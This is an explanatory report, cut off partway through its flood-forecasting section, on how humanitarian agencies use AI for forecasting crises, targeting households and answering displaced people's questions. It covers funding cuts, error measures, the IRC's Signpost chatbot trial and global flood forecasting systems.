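# AI in humanitarian relief: forecasting crises, acting early and choosing who receives aid

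## How relief aid is organised and where it falls short

Humanitarian relief is help for people whose lives a war, a disaster or an epidemic has put in danger. It includes food, water, shelter, medical care, protection from violence and, increasingly, cash. Relief organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly statistical models that learn patterns from past data, to help decide where that aid goes. A model may estimate whether a river will flood next week, how many people in a district will go hungry next season, or which households in a village are poorest. These estimates matter because there has never been enough aid for everyone who needs it, and the shortfall has grown considerably since 2024.

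### Who does what

Governments are primarily responsible for people on their territory. In most disasters, neighbours, local associations and the national health and civil protection services are the first to help. International organisations join when a state cannot cope or is itself fighting the war that caused the need. The UN divides its relief work among specialised agencies: the World Food Programme (WFP) provides food and cash, UNHCR looks after refugees, UNICEF covers children's nutrition, water and schooling, and the World Health Organization deals with outbreaks. No agency commands the others, but the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) brings them together, adds up the needs, publishes joint plans and manages some shared funds.

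The Red Cross and Red Crescent are separate from the UN. Nearly every country has a national society, whose volunteers often live where a disaster hits. An international federation supports these societies in disasters, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) works in wars and talks to all sides. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) deliver much of the aid, often under contract to a UN agency, and international NGOs hire local groups.

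Money passes down the same chain, and most of it comes from a handful of governments. In the Grand Bargain, a 2016 reform agreement, donors and agencies set a goal of sending 25% of humanitarian funding to local and national groups. Polity's *The state of international humanitarian funding to local and national actors* (2026) tracks that commitment. Ten years on, progress on the main reforms is slipping backwards, according to Knowledge4Policy's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the yearly funding study by ALNAP, a research network on relief. At an event described in ICVA's *ALNAP launch event sessions of the Global Humanitarian Assistance (GHA) 2026 Report* (2026), Anita Kattakhuzy of the NEAR Network raised the concern that OCHA is becoming a gatekeeper because it now manages a very large pool of government money.

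Relief organisations say they follow four principles. Humanity means relieving suffering wherever it occurs and protecting life and dignity. Neutrality means taking no side in a war or political dispute. Impartiality means giving aid according to need alone, with the most urgent cases first, whatever a person's nationality, religion, sex or politics. Independence means keeping relief decisions separate from the political, economic or military aims of donors and governments. Impartiality applies most directly to choosing who receives aid. A method that overlooks poor households more often in one ethnic group than in another violates this principle, even if nobody intended it to. Neutrality and independence apply to the data used, because an agency that builds its lists from one warring party's records can lose the other party's trust and, as a result, access to the territory that party controls.

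### One response, from warning to monitoring

In Nigeria, for example, the warning comes from the Cadre Harmonisé, a method that analysts across West Africa and the Sahel use to grade food insecurity district by district. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that in November 2026 they counted 26.8 million Nigerians at crisis level or worse, and projected 33.5 million for June to August 2027, the lean months before the harvest. The projection's lead time, the time between a forecast and the event it predicts, is about half a year.

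Survey teams assess needs by asking a sample of households what they have eaten and what they have had to sell, measuring children for malnutrition, checking market prices and counting people who have fled. In August 2026 more than 3.7 million people were displaced inside Nigeria, about two-thirds of them in Borno State in the north-east. OCHA and its partners use such findings to draw up an appeal, which is a plan with a budget. For 2026 they estimated that 5.9 million people in Nigeria needed aid, proposed to help 2.5 million of them and asked donors for $516.4 million, or roughly $207 per person. The plan centres on the north-east, which is partly why its estimate of people in need is so far below the national hunger figure.

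Agencies then choose who receives aid, usually by selecting districts and camps first and then households within them. An NGO registers the chosen families and hands out food or sends money to a card or phone. Some weeks later, monitoring staff call or visit a sample of families to ask whether the aid arrived and what happened to it. People who think the agency wrongly left them out can call a complaints line. In principle, agencies use this feedback to plan the next round. Nigeria's government is preparing to take over more of the coordination and financing in 2027, so federal and state officials will eventually be responsible for more of these steps.

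### Need and money at the end of 2026

OCHA publishes the sum of all such plans each December as the Global Humanitarian Overview. The newest edition covers 29 response plans, which require $37 billion to help 148 million people in 41 countries in 2027, according to Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026). That is $4 billion and 13 million people more than a year earlier. The UN estimates that about 234 million people are in need, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026). Even if fully funded, the plans would leave out about 86 million of them.

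OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) counted 239 million people in need and set out to help 135 million of them for $33 billion, with 87 million as the priority at a cost of $23 billion. OCHA's *The 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview* justifies putting some people first by the principle of impartiality, under which the most urgent distress takes priority.

Reports differ on how much of that money came in. Reuters' *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion* (2026) gives the 2026 appeal as about 71% funded, while Hürriyet Daily News gives 45%. The higher figure probably refers to the $23 billion priority plan, since 71% of that is about $16 billion, or close to half of the full $33 billion. Individual agencies can be much further short of their targets. UNHCR sought $8.5 billion for 2026 and had raised $2.9 billion by November, according to Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks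 $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026). It has cut its request for 2027 to $7.1 billion, although displacement is near a record high.

The fall in aid since 2024 is the steepest on record. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), the wealthy governments that report to its aid committee gave 23.1% less aid of all kinds in 2025 than in 2024. Their humanitarian aid fell by 35.8%, to $15.5 billion. The United States accounted for three-quarters of the fall in total aid. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it froze new commitments on January 20, 2025, and four days later ordered work on existing programmes to stop. Private donors did not make up the difference. That year the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, which exists to pay out quickly, received contributions from 62 governments and five private donors. The OECD expects aid of all kinds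 to fall by another 5.8% in 2026.

Other counts cover more donors and show a smaller fall. Knowledge4Policy's summary puts the drop in all international humanitarian funding at 20% in 2025 and almost a third since 2023. UN-coordinated appeals raised $16.6 billion in 2025, 35% of the amount requested. Of the money raised, 95% went to crises that had already lasted for years, which left little for new floods or droughts. The average long-running crisis has now had a response plan for 15 years.

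Fewer people get help as a result. OCHA's *Under fire and under pressure* counts 123 million people who received some aid in 2024 and nearly 98 million in 2025; for 2026 the figure is 95 million, and another 31 million people with severe needs got nothing. A second ALNAP study, reported in Federalna's *Humanitarni sistem pred jednim od najvećih slomova od Drugog svjetskog rata* (2026), puts the fall in recipients in 2025 at 64 million, compared with OCHA's 25 million. Because these estimates differ so much, any figure for "people reached" deserves some caution. Such figures also hide how little a person may have received. OCHA found that more than half of aid recipients in the Central African Republic got only a third of the expected amount. In Goma, in eastern Congo, relief for 600,000 displaced people did not meet one minimum humanitarian standard for eight months, according to Lowy Institute's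 *The aid system is doing less with less*.

### Working conditions at the front line

Conflict and blocked access limit relief, as does a lack of money. Governments and armed groups close roads, refuse permits and shell the places where people shelter. The UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, counted at least 117 aid workers killed in the first eleven months of 2026 and nearly 1,800 health facilities shut in the first six months. Survey teams usually cannot reach areas closed to food convoys, so the areas in greatest need tend to have the least data.

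Patchy or failed phone networks also hamper digital registration and mobile payments. Nigeria has several hundred languages, and people give wrong answers to questionnaires in a language they don't understand well. The country last completed a census in 2006, before the insurgency in the north-east drove people out of whole districts and into others, so every estimate of need per head relies on a guess about the current population.

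Staff are scarcer too. ALNAP estimates that up to 23% of jobs in the sector disappeared in 2025. People who collect and check data also lost their jobs, and *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data as U.N. seeks $8B* (Heilprin, 2026) reported that the cuts are weakening the information systems agencies use to work out who needs help most. The measured damage was modest at first. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* estimates that 68% of the essential crisis data across 22 operations was available and up to date, down from 74% a year earlier. Money also comes late, and food that arrives after the lean season is too late to help people through it. In mid-October 2026, the UN still lacked more than $8 billion, about a third of the funding for its priority plan.

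### Prediction, anticipation and targeting

Discussions of AI in relief often confuse three questions. The first is what will happen, such as whether a river will flood, the rains will fail or people will flee. A good prediction gives the probability of such an event at a particular place and date. The second question is whether to act before it happens. Relief workers call aid sent because of a forecast, before a shock strikes or before its worst effects, anticipatory action. It still makes up a small part of relief spending. Usually the parties agree in advance on a trigger, a forecast threshold that releases money or starts an action when crossed. Setting that threshold requires information the forecast doesn't contain: how much is lost by acting when no shock follows, what help can achieve in the time available and whether the cash is ready.

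The remaining question is who receives aid. Choosing those places or households is called targeting. It doesn't require a forecast, and most of it takes place after a shock or where poverty has lasted for decades. A method that answers one of these questions well may not help much with another. A river model may predict the water level to within a few centimetres without showing which families on the flood plain cannot afford to leave, and a detailed poverty map does not predict floods.

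### The usual ways of choosing households

The simplest methods are to aid everyone in the worst-hit areas, or everyone in a category such as families with small children, widows or people with disabilities. Both are quick and easy to explain, but they miss poor families who live outside the chosen areas or fit none of the chosen categories. Two more precise methods are the standard of comparison for anything AI offers.

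A proxy means test is a formula that estimates a household's consumption from visible traits. To build it, survey staff record in detail what a sample of households eat, buy and spend, which can take hours per family. An analyst then fits a regression, most simply ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where ŷ is the estimated consumption (usually its logarithm), each x is a trait such as an iron roof, a radio or the number of children, and each b is the weight that best fits the sample. Next, enumerators record only these traits for every household in the programme area, and the agency pays those whose estimate falls below a cut-off. Local officials cannot easily manipulate the method, but the traits change slowly. A family that lost its harvest last month still has its iron roof, so the formula is better at identifying lasting poverty than sudden poverty after a shock.

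Community-based targeting lets residents choose who receives aid. Typically, the agency tells residents how many households it can pay, and they meet, agree on what makes a family needy, and rank or name the neediest. Staff may compare lists from separate groups, such as men and women, and post the result so that people can object. Neighbours know things that questionnaires don't record, such as whose son has stopped sending money. But they may also favour the headman's relatives or forget newcomers in the camp, and their idea of poverty may differ from the programme's.

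### Measuring the errors

Evaluators check how often a method goes wrong by comparing its results with ground truth, meaning measurements taken on the spot, such as a full consumption survey. In an invented village of 100 households, 20 are poor by the programme's own definition, and the agency has money for 20 payments. It ranks the households by estimated need and pays the top 20. A survey then shows the following.

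| | Poor | Not poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Left out | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The eight poor households that receive no payment are exclusion errors, so the exclusion error rate is 8 in 20, or 40%. Recall, the share of poor households that the method selects, is 12 in 20, or 60%, and always equals one minus the exclusion error rate. The eight payments to households that are not poor are inclusion errors. Precision, the share of selected households that are poor, is also 12 in 20, or 60%. Some evaluators divide inclusion errors by the 20 households selected and get 40%, while others divide by the 80 that are not poor and get 10%, so inclusion error rates from two studies are comparable only if both use the same denominator.

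Recall and precision are equal here only because the number of payments equals the number of poor households. If the agency could fund 40 payments and 17 went to poor households, recall would rise to 85% and precision would fall to about 43%. If it could fund only ten, even a flawless method would leave out half the poor households. A better model would not reduce that part of the exclusion, because it results from the budget.

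The base rate is how common something is before any forecast or score is applied; 20% of households in the village are poor. It sets the standard a method must beat, since drawing lots for the 20 payments would reach four poor households on average. It also explains why accuracy, the share of all households a method classes correctly, is a poor guide. The method classes 84 of 100 households correctly, but paying nobody would still get 80 right.

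The same table works for forecasts if we read it as 100 past seasons, 20 of which brought drought. The trigger caught 12 droughts and missed eight. It also raised eight false alarms, so eight of the 20 payouts, or 40%, were in vain. The rarer the disaster, the more false alarms a given model produces for each real one. If only five seasons in 100 brought drought, and the model still caught 60% of droughts and raised a false alarm in 10% of seasons without one, it would catch three droughts and raise nine or ten false alarms. About three-quarters of the payouts would then be in vain.

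Two further measures cover the whole ranking, not just one cut-off. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the method ranks a randomly drawn poor household as needier than a randomly drawn one that is not poor; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The village has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one poor and one non-poor household. The table shows that 864 of these pairs are in the right order and 64 are in the wrong one. The order of the other 672 depends on how households are ranked within the selected group and within the group left out. The AUC could therefore be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.96 with the same 20 households paid.

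Rank correlation compares the method's full order, from poorest to richest, with the true order. It is 1 if the two orders agree, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose a method puts the 20 poor households at the bottom and orders the other 80 perfectly, but orders the 20 randomly. Its rank correlation is about 0.99 and its AUC is exactly 1. If a budget cut then leaves only ten payments, meant for the ten poorest households, about five of those households will be paid, no better than if lots were drawn among the 20.

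## Which relief tasks suit AI and which do not

An error rate that is tolerable in one relief task can be dangerous in another. If a model gets one in four summaries wrong, an analyst loses some time correcting them. At the same error rate, a model that tells people where they can sleep safely tonight may send some of them to a shelter that has closed. An agency therefore has to decide which tasks to use a model for before it compares models.

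### Five questions for sorting a task

AI can help when missing information is holding relief work up, but it may do little for a team that already knows who lives in a village and cannot reach it because the bridge is down. In *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact*, Mandefro (2026) compared 11 AI projects for NetHope, a technology consortium of aid groups, and found that the most useful ones addressed a specific bottleneck, such as piles of unread reports or slow hand-drawn mapping. Mandefro acknowledges that agencies tend to pick tidy problems for such projects. Their successes therefore probably make AI look better than it would on messier problems.

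**Do data and ground truth exist?** Language models have learned from enormous amounts of text, at least in the larger languages, but a displacement model needs years of consistent counts. The Danish Refugee Council lacked them when it built one. Such counts are getting scarcer. The International Organization for Migration covered all of Somalia in 2024 but expected to cover only four or five locations in 2026, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Changes to data availability on HDX in 2025*. Missing data can also make a place look safer than it is. *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026) describes crisis forecasts by the AI company Omdena, Utkar's employer, that gave risk scores that were too low where reports were late or missing, including in several of the most vulnerable places. Utkar advises analysts to flag such places for a closer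 look instead of ranking them as safe.

**Can a person check the output in time?** Checking has to be quicker than doing the job by hand, or the tool saves no time. A bilingual nurse can correct a draft translation faster than she can write one. Nobody can check a forecast before the date it refers to, but people can check how well the same method did in the past. The checker also needs enough time and knowledge, and permission to overrule the machine, because tired staff tend to approve text that looks plausible. As a safeguard, the UK Home Office set up a search assistant for asylum caseworkers so that they have to open the full policy document before they can decide a case.

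AI is better suited to relief tasks where someone can undo its errors. An analyst can refile a misfiled report, but no one can undo six weeks of missed treatment for a malnourished child.

**Who is harmed before an error is corrected?** A bad summary usually means an extra hour's work for staff, whereas bad legal advice may get an asylum seeker deported. People who depend on aid can seldom switch to another provider.

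AI suits a relief task only if lack of information is the obstacle. If the data are missing, the agency should collect them first. Where someone can easily check each output, the model can draft and a person should decide, even when the stakes are high. Where nobody can check each output, the model should run without review only if mistakes are easy to reverse and the agency itself bears the consequences. In the remaining cases, the agency needs to test the model against past events, check a sample of its outputs and give people a way to object. If it can't do all three, it should not use the model.

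| Task | Is information the obstacle? | Data and ground truth | Can a person check in time? | Can errors be undone, and who bears them? | Reasonable role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Often | Plentiful in large languages, thin in many local ones | Yes, if a speaker is on hand | A notice, usually; an evacuation order, no. Readers bear them | Draft; a speaker checks anything on safety, health or rights |
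| Summarising reports | Yes | The reports themselves | Yes, against the original | Mostly. Staff first, then people whose needs the summary omits | Wide use, with links to the source |
| Answering people's questions | Yes | Lists of services, which go out of date | Yes, if staff see replies before sending | Often not. The person asking | Draft for a moderator; sensitive cases go straight to staff |
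| Routing supplies | Partly; fuel and permits matter as much | Good for stocks, patchy for roads | Yes, by dispatcher and driver | Delays, yes; an ambush, no. Drivers and people waiting | Suggest routes; local staff choose |
| Transcribing clinic records | Yes | The paper page | Yes, but it is tedious | Yes, if staff catch them before treatment changes. The patient | Use with sample checks; keep the paper |
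| Forecasting | Yes | Good for rivers with gauges, poor for wars | Only the past record | Rarely. People whom the forecast missed | Use after tests on past events |
| Selecting households | Partly; the budget sets the number | Surveys, which are costly and age fast | Only a sample, by visiting | Late aid cannot replace missed meals. The family left out | Use only with a survey test and an appeal route |
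| Negotiating access | Seldom; consent is | Few records, no agreed right answer | Not during a conversation | Rarely. Staff and civilians | Background reading and translation; people negotiate |

Forecasting and household selection are the hardest to judge from such a table because the answers depend on the hazard, place and method. Routing is a classic computing problem when the map is accurate. Models can find unmapped roads in satellite images, but the map soon becomes outdated unless local people update it, and drivers often learn of a new checkpoint before anyone enters it in a database. Negotiation differs in kind because a commander who lets a convoy through is weighing trust, advantage and orders from above, and no dataset shows what he would have done if the agency had put its request differently.

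For every row in the table, it also matters who will maintain the tool. The DEEP platform helped analysts extract facts from crisis reports, and Mandefro describes it as widely used and valued, but it closed in 2024 because its funding ended.

### The Signpost test

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an NGO that works mainly with refugees, has run a long trial of one of the riskier tasks in the table. Since 2015 its Signpost service has published local information on shelter, health care and asylum through websites and social media. Moderators, many of them displaced themselves, also answer individual questions. *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (Beaty, 2024) reports the IRC's example of a typical question, which comes from a Salvadoran woman who is crossing Mexico with her son and needs a shelter and services for the child. Signpost's assistant retrieves relevant information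 that local organisations have vetted, and a language model then writes a reply from it.

Before clients saw any of these replies, the IRC ran the assistant for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya, according to *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (Annan, 2026). During that time, moderators and protection officers, the staff who deal with violence and abuse, scored the answers against three standards. Signpost defines these standards roughly as follows.

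- Safe: the reply contains no opinions, stereotypes or political statements, keeps confidences, and passes the person to an expert when the case calls for one.
- Client-centred: it deals with this person's most urgent concern directly and in plain words, without pasting in stock text.
- Trauma-informed: it matches the person's tone and offers an appropriate amount of emotional support.

Signpost later added a fourth standard, on managing expectations, because protection officers noticed that chatbots were ordering people about.

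Over the six months the pass rate rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. The IRC still decided the assistant was not good enough to work alone. According to Annan, a person checked each reply before a client saw it, and the IRC kept the most sensitive questions away from the model.

I would treat these numbers as rough. The IRC was testing its own product, its own staff scored the answers, and Annan gives the rates without the number of answers behind them. The speed figure is also based on staff reports. The IRC elsewhere calls it a productivity gain of nearly 70%, so a moderator who used to handle ten questions an hour would now handle about 17. More important, the scoring had no separate standard for accuracy. Signpost's team considered one and concluded that the other standards partly covered it. A kind, clear and relevant reply could perhaps have passed even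 if it gave an out-of-date address.

The age of the models matters too, because the test probably used models from around 2024, several generations behind those on sale in December 2026. Beaty reported in November 2024 that the assistant was then operating in the same four countries and combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but didn't name versions. Annan doesn't name the models either, and the IRC has apparently not published a repeat on newer ones. Today's models would very likely do better on tone and clarity, but only a rerun with the same standards and languages would show whether they do well enough to answer unsupervised.

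The IRC has since built a platform for making "agents", assistants with a set role, limits on what they may answer and rules for handing a case over. It has piloted them in eight countries, and in some places they deal with users directly. It is still evaluating them and gives no pass rate, so the strongest published evidence concerns replies that a person reviewed.

Counts of the people the assistant has served differ widely. Mandefro puts Signpost AI's users at 1.9 million, while *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, a page by data.org, which helped fund the work, lists 9,202 people served. Signpost as a whole has reached about 20 million people since 2015, nearly 591,000 of them through one-to-one guidance from moderators. The larger totals probably include many people who only read Signpost's pages.

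### Models that guess

When the answer isn't in its library, an assistant should admit it and ask a colleague, as a good moderator would. Language models differ greatly in how often they guess instead, and a model's overall rank is a poor guide to this. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses on factual questions that it cannot answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, yet at maximum effort that model guessed on 59% of such questions. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October, gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

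Suppose displaced people send in 1,000 questions and the model lacks the answer to 200. If it answers wrongly in 59% of those cases, it would produce 118 wrong answers that read like right ones. At a rate of 4%, it would produce eight and decline to answer the other 192. The real numbers should be lower for a tool like Signpost's, because the firm's test measures recall from memory and Signpost's model works from retrieved text. But that text can be incomplete, or out of date if a clinic has moved. A cautious model also refers more questions to the moderators, so an agency should count both wrong answers and referrals when choosing a model.

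The quality of AI replies also varies by language. Signpost has struggled to get good replies in Farsi and Somali, according to Mandefro. A second program, called a guardrail, can check each reply against a written policy before it goes out, but its judgments can vary by language too. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a study on the blog of the software company Mozilla.ai, tested 30 refugee scenarios in English and the same 30 in Farsi on Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small, and had three guardrails judge the replies. The guardrails scored the two languages differently under the same policy. All three models are old by now, but buyers should still test both the assistant and its guardrail in every language that clients use.

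### What aid workers already use

Most aid workers started using AI before their employers had decided which tasks it suits. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy, a training body, and Data Friendly Space, an NGO that builds data tools, surveyed 2,539 people in 144 countries and territories in May and June 2025. In the Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025), 93% said they had used AI tools and 70% used them daily or weekly. Only 8% described AI as widely integrated in their organisation, and 22% had a formal policy to follow.

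The two groups repeated the survey in January 2026 with 1,729 respondents. According to the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), daily or weekly use had risen to 75%, but only 9% reported wide integration and 23% a formal policy. About 30% used agents, software that takes actions on the user's behalf. Staff at local organisations were the most likely to use AI daily and the least likely to report a policy (13%, against 39% in UN agencies).

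People in humanitarian relief mainly use commercial chatbots to write, edit, research, summarise and translate. These everyday uses have spread fastest and are also the easiest to check. Fewer than 10% of people in the field use AI for forecasting, satellite images, machine learning or coding, so only a small group of specialists works with the methods used to decide when money goes out and who receives it.

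Belief in AI's benefits has grown faster than its use. The share of respondents who thought AI had made their work more efficient rose from 47% to 65%, and the share who thought it had improved decisions rose from 38% to 54%. These are the opinions of volunteers whom the organisers found largely through their own networks, including an online course platform, and who are likely to be keener on technology than the average aid worker. Data Friendly Space also owns an AI product for the sector. Some of the change may reflect differences in who answered the second time.

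Measured gains in office work are harder to find. Mercy Corps reported that its internal chatbots improved document synthesis by 40–60%, but Mandefro, who collected the figure, did not audit it. ReliefWeb, OCHA's information site, tried AI partly because local groups now produce more reports in languages that the site had long under-represented. Internal reorganisation prevented it from completing all its plans.

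Legal help is one of the riskier tasks for AI. At a Geneva summit in July 2026, UNHCR showed an assistant for lawyers who represent refugees, and a lawyer can look up a cited rule before relying on it. RSN, a refugee rights group, built a prototype chatbot for asylum seekers in Turkey and reported concerns about factual errors, bias and privacy. The two tools may use much the same technology, but an asylum seeker is far less likely than a lawyer to spot a mistake.

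### Trials and targets

Announcements often mix what a project has done with what its managers hope for. The table lists the two separately for Signpost and three other projects.

| Project | Done or measured so far | Target or plan |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost assistant | 77% of answers passed; staff reported working about 70% faster, with human review | In 2024: reach half of all displaced people within three years |
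| aprendIA | 4,700 teachers in north-east Nigeria, up from about 400 | Over 22,000 teachers and nearly 1 million children by the end of 2026; 6.9 million children by 2028, at $0.20 each |
| Clinic record capture | In testing | Replace copying by hand; flag children who drop out of treatment |
| Remotely driven trucks | Tests in Germany | Field trial in Uganda in 2028 |

aprendIA is the IRC's teaching tool, a chatbot that gives teachers short courses and day-to-day classroom advice over WhatsApp. It suits its setting well, since teachers already own the phones and can read a reply whenever the signal returns. They can also ignore a silly suggestion. Its headline numbers need some unpacking, though. Nearly a million children divided by 22,000 teachers is about 45 each, roughly a large class, so the target seems to count the pupils of every teacher who has the tool. On the same basis, 4,700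 teachers would mean some 210,000 children, and $0.20 per child comes to about $9 per teacher. None of this shows whether the children learn more.

In the clinics, health workers record each malnourished child on paper and someone copies the page by hand, which introduces mistakes. The IRC is testing software that turns a photo of the page into a digital record. A good test would count wrong digits as well as the time saved. Clinics commonly treat an upper-arm measurement below 11.5 cm as severe malnutrition, so software that reads 11.4 as 11.9 would move a child out of the severe group, and an automatic range check would not catch the error because both values are plausible. Annan reports no error rate so far, either for this software or for the IRC's plan to find uncounted children on satellite images. The plan's figure of "10 to 20% more children" is a hope for pilots in Somalia that had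 not begun in October.

The most visible of the four is WFP's Sherp, an amphibious truck made in Ukraine that floats, drives through swamp and climbs obstacles up to a metre high. WFP's drivers already use it in Sudan, South Sudan and Uganda, and some of the agency's drivers have died on the job. WFP therefore asked the German Aerospace Centre to add cameras, sensors and software so that someone in a control room in a safe area can steer the truck over the last and most dangerous stretch. In Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026), project coordinator Armin Wedler said full autonomy was technically possible but a human had to stay in control, because there are no streets and hungry crowds may suddenly surround the truck. His reasoning fits the sorting questions, because a vehicle in a crowd can kill someone in a second and the people around it would suffer from a mistake.

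### What AI cannot supply

Driving the Sherp remotely keeps the driver out of danger, but the truck still needs permission to cross a front line. Permission may even be harder to get, because a soldier at a checkpoint could easily suspect that a driverless vehicle with cameras and a drone pad is being used for spying. AI can translate the request, but consent from armed parties comes from long contact, a reputation for neutrality, and sometimes pressure from governments they listen to.

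AI cannot replace the billions that donors have withdrawn since 2024. A better model can help an agency spend $10 million more wisely, and cheaper office work may free some of that money for food. But running AI also costs money every year, for retraining, computing and scarce specialists. The ICRC struggled to keep the skills it needed for its own population-mapping tool and had to turn to contractors.

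Better information also does not create political will. Governments have ignored many accurate warnings, and some block relief because they know who would receive it.

The last gap is deciding whose need comes first. Suppose an agency has treatment for 1,000 children. In one district, 1,000 children are likely to die without it, but they are costly to reach and the money would cover only 400 of them. In another, 1,000 children are at lower risk and the agency could treat them all. A model may estimate the deaths averted in each place, but somebody has to decide whether to save the most lives, start with the worst off or divide the aid evenly. If nobody makes that choice openly, the analyst makes it by picking the quantity for the model to maximise. In *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?*, Kapila (2026) argues that AI can make aid delivery more efficient, but nobody can code it to make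 moral choices.

### The argument over wide adoption

Annan argues for going "all in" on AI partly because aid is short, and agencies that keep working in the old way will help fewer people. People are also harmed when a question waits three days for a moderator or when nobody has time to read a clinic file. She also argues that relief organisations should be among the first to use these systems so that they can lead in reducing the risks. The IRC now uses AI in 20 projects. In July 2026 the IRC (2026) urged technology companies and philanthropists to pay for more such tools.

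Sceptics draw a different conclusion from the same shortage. *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, an essay on lessons from the data-collection tool KoboToolbox, calls AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity". On this view, the sector is offered efficiency in place of adequate funding. Others doubt that the tools will reach the people who most need them. Degan Ali, who heads Adeso, a nonprofit in Somalia and Kenya, told Beaty that a chatbot is useless without a device, electricity and a connection, and that few local groups can send anyone to the conferences where others settle the ethical questions. Helen McElhinney of CDAC Network, an alliance for trustworthy information in crises, wants agencies to tell people when a model analyses their information and who is responsible for decisions it influences. In *SAFE AI*, she and Tjalve have since turned such demands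 into a governance framework with a readiness checklist and a transparency card. Mandefro found no shared rule on whether the developer, the agency or the funder is responsible when a model causes harm.

Much of this disagreement depends on what would happen without the tool. If people would otherwise get no answer, a draft that a moderator corrects is plainly better, and the sceptics' objections are weak. Their objections are much stronger if an agency removes the moderator to save a salary. The IRC's results support using the tool with a moderator but don't yet support using it without one, and a donor who hears "70% faster" may well see a reason to pay for fewer moderators.

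## Forecasting floods, storms and drought

An agency has to judge a flood forecast by its past record and by the method behind it. Forecasters work in four steps, estimating how much rain will fall, how much water will run down the river, which land it will cover, and who and what is in its way. They now use machine learning for much of the first two steps but for rather little of the last, which matters most for relief.

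### From rain to flooded fields

**Weather.** A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Forecasters run it many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of runs with heavy rain gives a rough probability of it. An AI weather model learns from decades of records how one day's weather follows from another's, and needs far less computing power. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both kinds. Zsoter, Chevallier and colleagues report in *AI takes CEMS flood forecasting into a new era* that ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, is often more accurate than its physical model. The improvement is smaller for extreme rain, mainly because AIFS uses a 28 km grid and the physical model a 9 km one.

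AI weather models also tend to smooth out extremes. Developers usually train them to minimise squared error, which favours moderate values when the place or timing of a storm is uncertain. Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, added rainfall forecasts from GraphCast, an AI weather model, to Google's river model. The timing of the flow forecasts improved, but the predicted flows varied less than the real ones.

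**River flow.** A physical river model tracks water through snow, soil and channels, and hydrologists adjust its settings until it matches past measurements. The usual machine-learning replacement is an LSTM, a neural network with a running memory. Each day it updates that memory roughly as cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ, where c is the stored information, g is the new information from that day's weather, f is the share of the old information it keeps, and i is the share of the new information it adds. It learns how to set f and i from data on thousands of rivers. Part of the memory can end up tracking snowpack or soil moisture, although nobody programmed it to.

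Engineers can use the shape of the terrain to calculate where floodwater will spread. Google also uses a neural network for this. According to slides in CIROH's *DL for Flood Forecasting* (2026), the network combines the forecast flow's rank in the gauge's history with the latest value for each map pixel, and gives the probability that the pixel will be wet.

**People and crops.** The last step is to lay the flood map over maps of homes, fields and roads, which requires a rough idea of how a given depth of water affects them. Aid agencies and researchers who met in Heidelberg in June 2025 concluded that forecasts must be tied to such impacts. HeiGIT's *Artificial Intelligence in Anticipatory Action*, an account of the meeting, adds that AI often does worse at this where data are scarce, particularly in conflicts.

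Errors in each step carry over to the next. If a river forecast is right 70% of the time, and the map then places the water correctly in 80% of those cases, a village gets a correct forecast 56% of the time. As lead times grow, errors in the rain forecast usually reduce accuracy the most. ECMWF measured this with AIFL, its 2026 river model, by keeping the model fixed and giving it progressively older weather forecasts. The median score fell from 0.66 with one-day-old forecasts to 0.22 with ten-day-old ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

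### The systems agencies use

Most agencies start with one of two free global services and, where possible, the national one.

| System | How it estimates river flow | Forecast length | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloFAS, the EU's Global Flood Awareness System | Physical model, run many times | Up to 30 days | Errors specific to a river; changes between versions |
| Google's Flood Hub | LSTM with several weather sources | 7 days | Few published counts of floods caught by the current version |
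| AIFL, from ECMWF | LSTM with ECMWF's weather forecasts | 10 days | Misses most of the rarer floods |
| Bangladesh's national flood centre | Dense river gauges, weather forecasts and satellite images | 3 days | Short notice |

GloFAS was purely physical until September 2025, when it also began using rain forecasts from the AI model AIFS. A physical model still turns the rain into river flow. Version 5, calibrated at more than 5,300 gauges, was on the agenda in Space4Water's *5th CEMS Global Flood Forecasting and Monitoring Meeting* in April 2026 as the next major release. The comparisons below mostly use version 4.

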